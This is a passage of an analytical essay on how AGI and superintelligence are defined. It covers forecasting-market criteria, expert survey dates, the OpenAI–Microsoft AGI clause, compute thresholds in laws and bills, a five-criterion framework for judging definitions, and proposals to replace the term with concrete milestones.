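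The requirement for a single system is also disputed. It is meant to exclude a bundle of specialised programs, and the system must be able to explain its reasoning on an exam question or report its progress in a game. The forum post *None of these indicators actually imply that the “AGI” meeting them would* objects that a developer could train one large language model further on exactly the listed tasks. That model would count as unified because it could do all of them and discuss its work, but it might be no more general than before.

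Metaculus has also changed one of the criteria. Ånestrand quotes the general AI question as requiring at least 75 per cent in every MMLU subject and an average of 90. By March 2026 only the average remained. A system that scored 91 per cent in 56 subjects and 40 per cent in the last would average just above 90, so it would fail under the old rule but pass under the new one. Forecasts made before and after the change are therefore about slightly different events. The change may still have been sensible, because researchers who rechecked MMLU in 2024 found errors in more than half of the virology questions they examined. Even a perfect virologist might have missed the 75 per cent mark.

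Developers also stop running old tests. Ånestrand found that most of the best models of early 2025 had no published score on MMLU or APPS. The general AI question allows for this by accepting any of three kinds of evidence: a demonstration of all four abilities, a "confident credible statement" by the developer that its system has them, or a majority vote of the question's author and two experts he chooses.

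Some forecasters leave the term undefined. One Manifold market depends on monthly polls that ask users whether weak AGI exists, without defining it. About a third said yes when the market opened, and the trend pointed to a majority by February 2025. A poll always produces an answer, but it measures how people use the word, and usage can change without any change in the machines. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025* relied instead on agreement among industry experts, and one trader refused to bet on the grounds that such experts are biased.

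### How much of the spread in dates comes from definitions?

Surveys of specialists give much later dates than Metaculus. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers, which framed the question in two ways. The median answer was 2047 for when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply.

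The wording of the questions seems to explain this gap of 69 years. People who think about surgeons and novelists may imagine obstacles that don't occur to people who think about "tasks". The definitions can't explain the gap. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every job, and full automation should come no later than the first milestone. A difference in expertise is also an unlikely explanation, because AI Impacts put the two versions to different, randomly chosen respondents.

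The Forecasting Research Institute used a demanding definition of AGI in its survey of April and May 2026. AGI had to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming it arrived by then, the median forecast for its arrival was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

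That condition makes the dates earlier than they would be without it. With a 20 per cent chance of no AGI by 2100, the experts' overall probability of AGI reaches 50 per cent only when their conditional forecast reaches 62.5 per cent (0.5/0.8), which happens some time after 2050. Metaculus's medians have no such condition.

The institute's date of 2050 is about 20 years later than the Metaculus median for general AI. Some of this gap must come from the definitions, because outperforming nine out of ten professionals in every desk job, as the institute requires, is much harder than passing Metaculus's four tests. The institute's definition is easier in one way, because it doesn't require a robot. The institute also asked different people, which may explain some of the gap.

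Comparing forecasts that differ in only one respect gives a better estimate of how much definitions matter. Similar crowds answer the two Metaculus questions, and the different criteria now account for a gap of about three years. The institute's experts and superforecasters used the same definition and also differed by three years. AI Impacts' two versions should have produced nearly the same date, or an earlier one for occupations, but the dates were 69 years apart. These comparisons suggest that definitions explain a modest part of the spread, and that the way people respond to a question can matter far more. To measure the effect of definitions properly, a survey would have to ask the same forecasters about several definitions side by side, so that they could notice when their answers conflicted.

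### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, a large amount of money depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. Microsoft's early investment gave it rights to use OpenAI's technology, but not AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, using the definition in its charter. The contract therefore relied on the board's opinion, even though OpenAI would gain if the board said yes.

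In December 2024, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft had added a financial criterion. OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This sum came from OpenAI's limits on investors' returns and was unrelated to human abilities. It was reasonable as a contract term because it protected Microsoft from losing access to the technology before earning its return.

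The $100 billion profit criterion could fail as a definition of AGI in two ways. A company could make that much from one extremely popular but narrow product, while a machine that matched people at everything might make no profit if competitors sold similar machines at cost. The criterion also reportedly concerned the capability to generate profits rather than profits already earned, so someone would still have had to judge a forecast.

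In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that if OpenAI declared AGI, an independent expert panel would have to verify the claim. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified it. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end at verification or in 2030, whichever came first, but its rights to models and products would last until 2032 and include models built after AGI.

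The panel took the final decision away from a party with an interest in it. But the announcement didn't name the panel's members or specify a test, so the decision would have depended on experts' opinions about an undefined term. Two panels with different members could have reached opposite verdicts on the same system, as Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Joscha Bach presumably would.

The same agreement used limits on computing power where the companies needed a threshold immediately. Microsoft gained the right to pursue AGI on its own, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, its models had to stay within those limits. An engineer can check such limits from records without deciding what intelligence is.

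OpenAI and Microsoft revised their terms again in April 2026. OpenAI's revenue-share payments are now capped in total and run until 2030, regardless of its technological progress, and Microsoft's licence runs until 2032. These terms depend on dates and a sum of money, which an accountant can check, so what OpenAI owed Microsoft didn't change when Greg Brockman welcomed the AGI era five months later.

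### Laws that count computation

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. It describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This wording is close to Bostrom's and, like his, doesn't specify how large the margin must be or which tasks can be excepted. These gaps hardly matter in a public appeal, because the signatories only have to agree on a direction, but a court applying the ban would need a more precise definition. Because the ban is on development, the court would also have to judge a system that nobody had built yet.

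The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, defines "artificial superintelligence" as a system that can work autonomously for long periods, matches or exceeds human performance across most or all domains, and is potentially able to modify itself in ways that escape human control. Most writers call a system that matches people in most domains AGI, so a system could be superintelligent under this bill and fall far short of the Statement's description. The duty to submit systems for testing doesn't depend on this definition, and instead applies to systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

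The European Union and California set legal thresholds by training compute, without defining AGI or superintelligence. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, though the developer can argue otherwise. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and adds duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations.

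A developer can estimate the figure before training starts. The usual approximation is

operations ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. The European presumption would apply to this model, California's threshold would not, and the draft treaty would have banned it.

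Training compute is easy to check and, unlike the results of tests on a finished system, available in advance. But it measures what went into a model, and the same amount produces a more capable model every year. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute language models need to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, after four years a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using about 1.6 × 10^24, well under the Californian and European thresholds. Training compute also leaves out the harness and the reasoning a model does during use, both of which can greatly change its results. A legislature that relies on compute has to keep revising the number or add tests of what the models can do.

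In September 2026, six technology executives signed a White House accord with "Super Intelligence" in its title. The commitments that the Associated Press described are internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company can meet these commitments without anyone deciding whether its systems are superintelligent.

### A framework for judging AGI claims

Aguilera Briones, who works on business innovation at the Universidad Internacional de Investigación México, proposes a framework, DAF-AGI, that scores each definition as high, partial or low on five criteria. The criteria are that competent people could agree on the result of a test, that the definition requires breadth a claimant can't adjust after seeing the scores, that it is explicit about whether the machine must set its own goals, that its comparison group is precise, and that its threshold keeps its meaning over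 time.

He groups definitions by what they count as an achievement and scores one example of each.

| What counts (example scored) | Testable | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison group | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating people at tasks (popular claims) | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Doing paid work (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Position on a scale (Levels of AGI) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
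| Profile of human abilities (the ten-domain score) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Learning new skills efficiently (ARC-AGI) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

A sixth position is that AGI has no agreed meaning and perhaps shouldn't have one. It scores low on testability and can't be scored on the other criteria.

Alongside the scores, the framework records who wrote a definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies success, whether outsiders can verify or appeal, and who may change the rule. Aguilera Briones keeps these facts separate because a company can write an excellent definition and still be a poor judge of whether its system meets that definition.

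His warning concerns the definitions in the first row. If the company claiming AGI also picks the tasks, it is judging itself by its own test. It can choose tasks its system already does well, which will make the system look general. He adds that the scores may still be accurate. The general AI question on Metaculus is open to a version of this problem because a developer's statement can be enough to resolve it, although the developer can't choose the criteria.

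He illustrates the framework with the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Someone who defines AGI by task results can accept this claim if the tasks are broad enough. Under the charter's definition, the claim can't be judged without evidence about jobs. Levels of AGI classifies current systems as "Emerging". The claim fails on the ten-domain score, which also uses a well-educated adult as the standard, because the score requires a full profile of abilities and GPT-5 had no long-term memory storage.

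The claim also failed under ARC-AGI, but the evidence for that verdict soon became outdated. The best entry in the 2025 competition on the second version scored 24 per cent, whereas forecasters on Metaculus now expect a top score of 96.5 per cent before 2027. This doesn't contradict Aguilera Briones, who ties his verdicts to sources from 2024 and 2025, but it shows that two definitions with identical scores in his table can lead to different verdicts as machines improve. The framework can be used to identify a badly written definition, but not to choose between two well-written ones that measure different things.

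Some of his ratings are also debatable. He rates the ten-domain score high on testability because psychologists have used such tests for a century, but without a fixed set of questions, graders can still disagree about a model's total. He chose the criteria, examples and ratings himself, and he acknowledges that nobody has tested whether independent raters would agree with them.

He designed the framework for public verdicts on whether AGI has arrived, and says other purposes would need different priorities. For instance, a rule meant to trigger precautions early should accept some false alarms. This reasoning is a fair defence of compute thresholds, which are poor measures of intelligence but can be useful for deciding whose models to inspect.

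He also thinks governments should be able to contest and revise the definitions they import. A country can build its own data centres and still regulate AI by a threshold that a foreign laboratory wrote. In his view, letting a national ministry or a favoured local company set the definition instead wouldn't solve this unless the public could challenge that definition too.

### Replacing the words with milestones

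Some researchers would rather drop both terms. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a declaration of AGI wouldn't tell governments or businesses what to do. The effects of a capable AI system depend on how people adopt it, which may take decades, whereas a nuclear explosion is unmistakable and has immediate consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead track how AI spreads through particular industries and what it does there.

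Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, has proposed milestones based on what AI systems could do without people. Examples include whether they could keep AI research going if all the human researchers left, and whether they could also run the factories and power stations that the research needs. These milestones concern the possibilities that make AGI worth arguing about, and they don't require anyone to choose a typical human for comparison.

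Narrower milestones have usually proved decidable. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* lists AI researchers' forecasts for particular tasks. The researchers expected machines to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, match the top competitors in the Putnam mathematics contest in 2051, and prove theorems fit for the best mathematics journals in 2066. The mathematical results of 2026 make the last date look about 40 years too late, an error that can be seen without defining intelligence.

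A milestone may turn out to measure something nobody cares about. Montezuma's Revenge was a sensible choice in 2020, when programs struggled with games that offered few rewards along the way, but hardly anyone would now change their plans because a model had explored 24 rooms. Ånestrand warns that a system could meet every criterion for general AI on Metaculus and still be unable to act independently enough to replace workers. Traders in Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak* gave a 76 per cent chance that the first system to qualify would fall short of AGI. But the market had only a handful of traders, and its resolution depends on whether its creator feels comfortable calling the system AGI.

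Forecasters could ask directly about AGI's consequences. On Metaculus, 28 people have estimated the share of Americans who will have jobs five years after AGI, and their median estimate is 39.7 per cent, compared with roughly 60 per cent today. A question about when employment will fall below 40 per cent needs no definition of AGI, because monthly government statistics can settle it. However, a recession or an ageing population could also lower the employment rate, and the rate would fall only after people had lost their jobs.

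Cotra's questions could give earlier warning, but they are harder to settle. A leading company is unlikely to take its researchers off their work for a year to see whether AI systems can do it without them. But it could try this on a single project for a month, and have outside researchers judge the work without knowing which projects had people on them.
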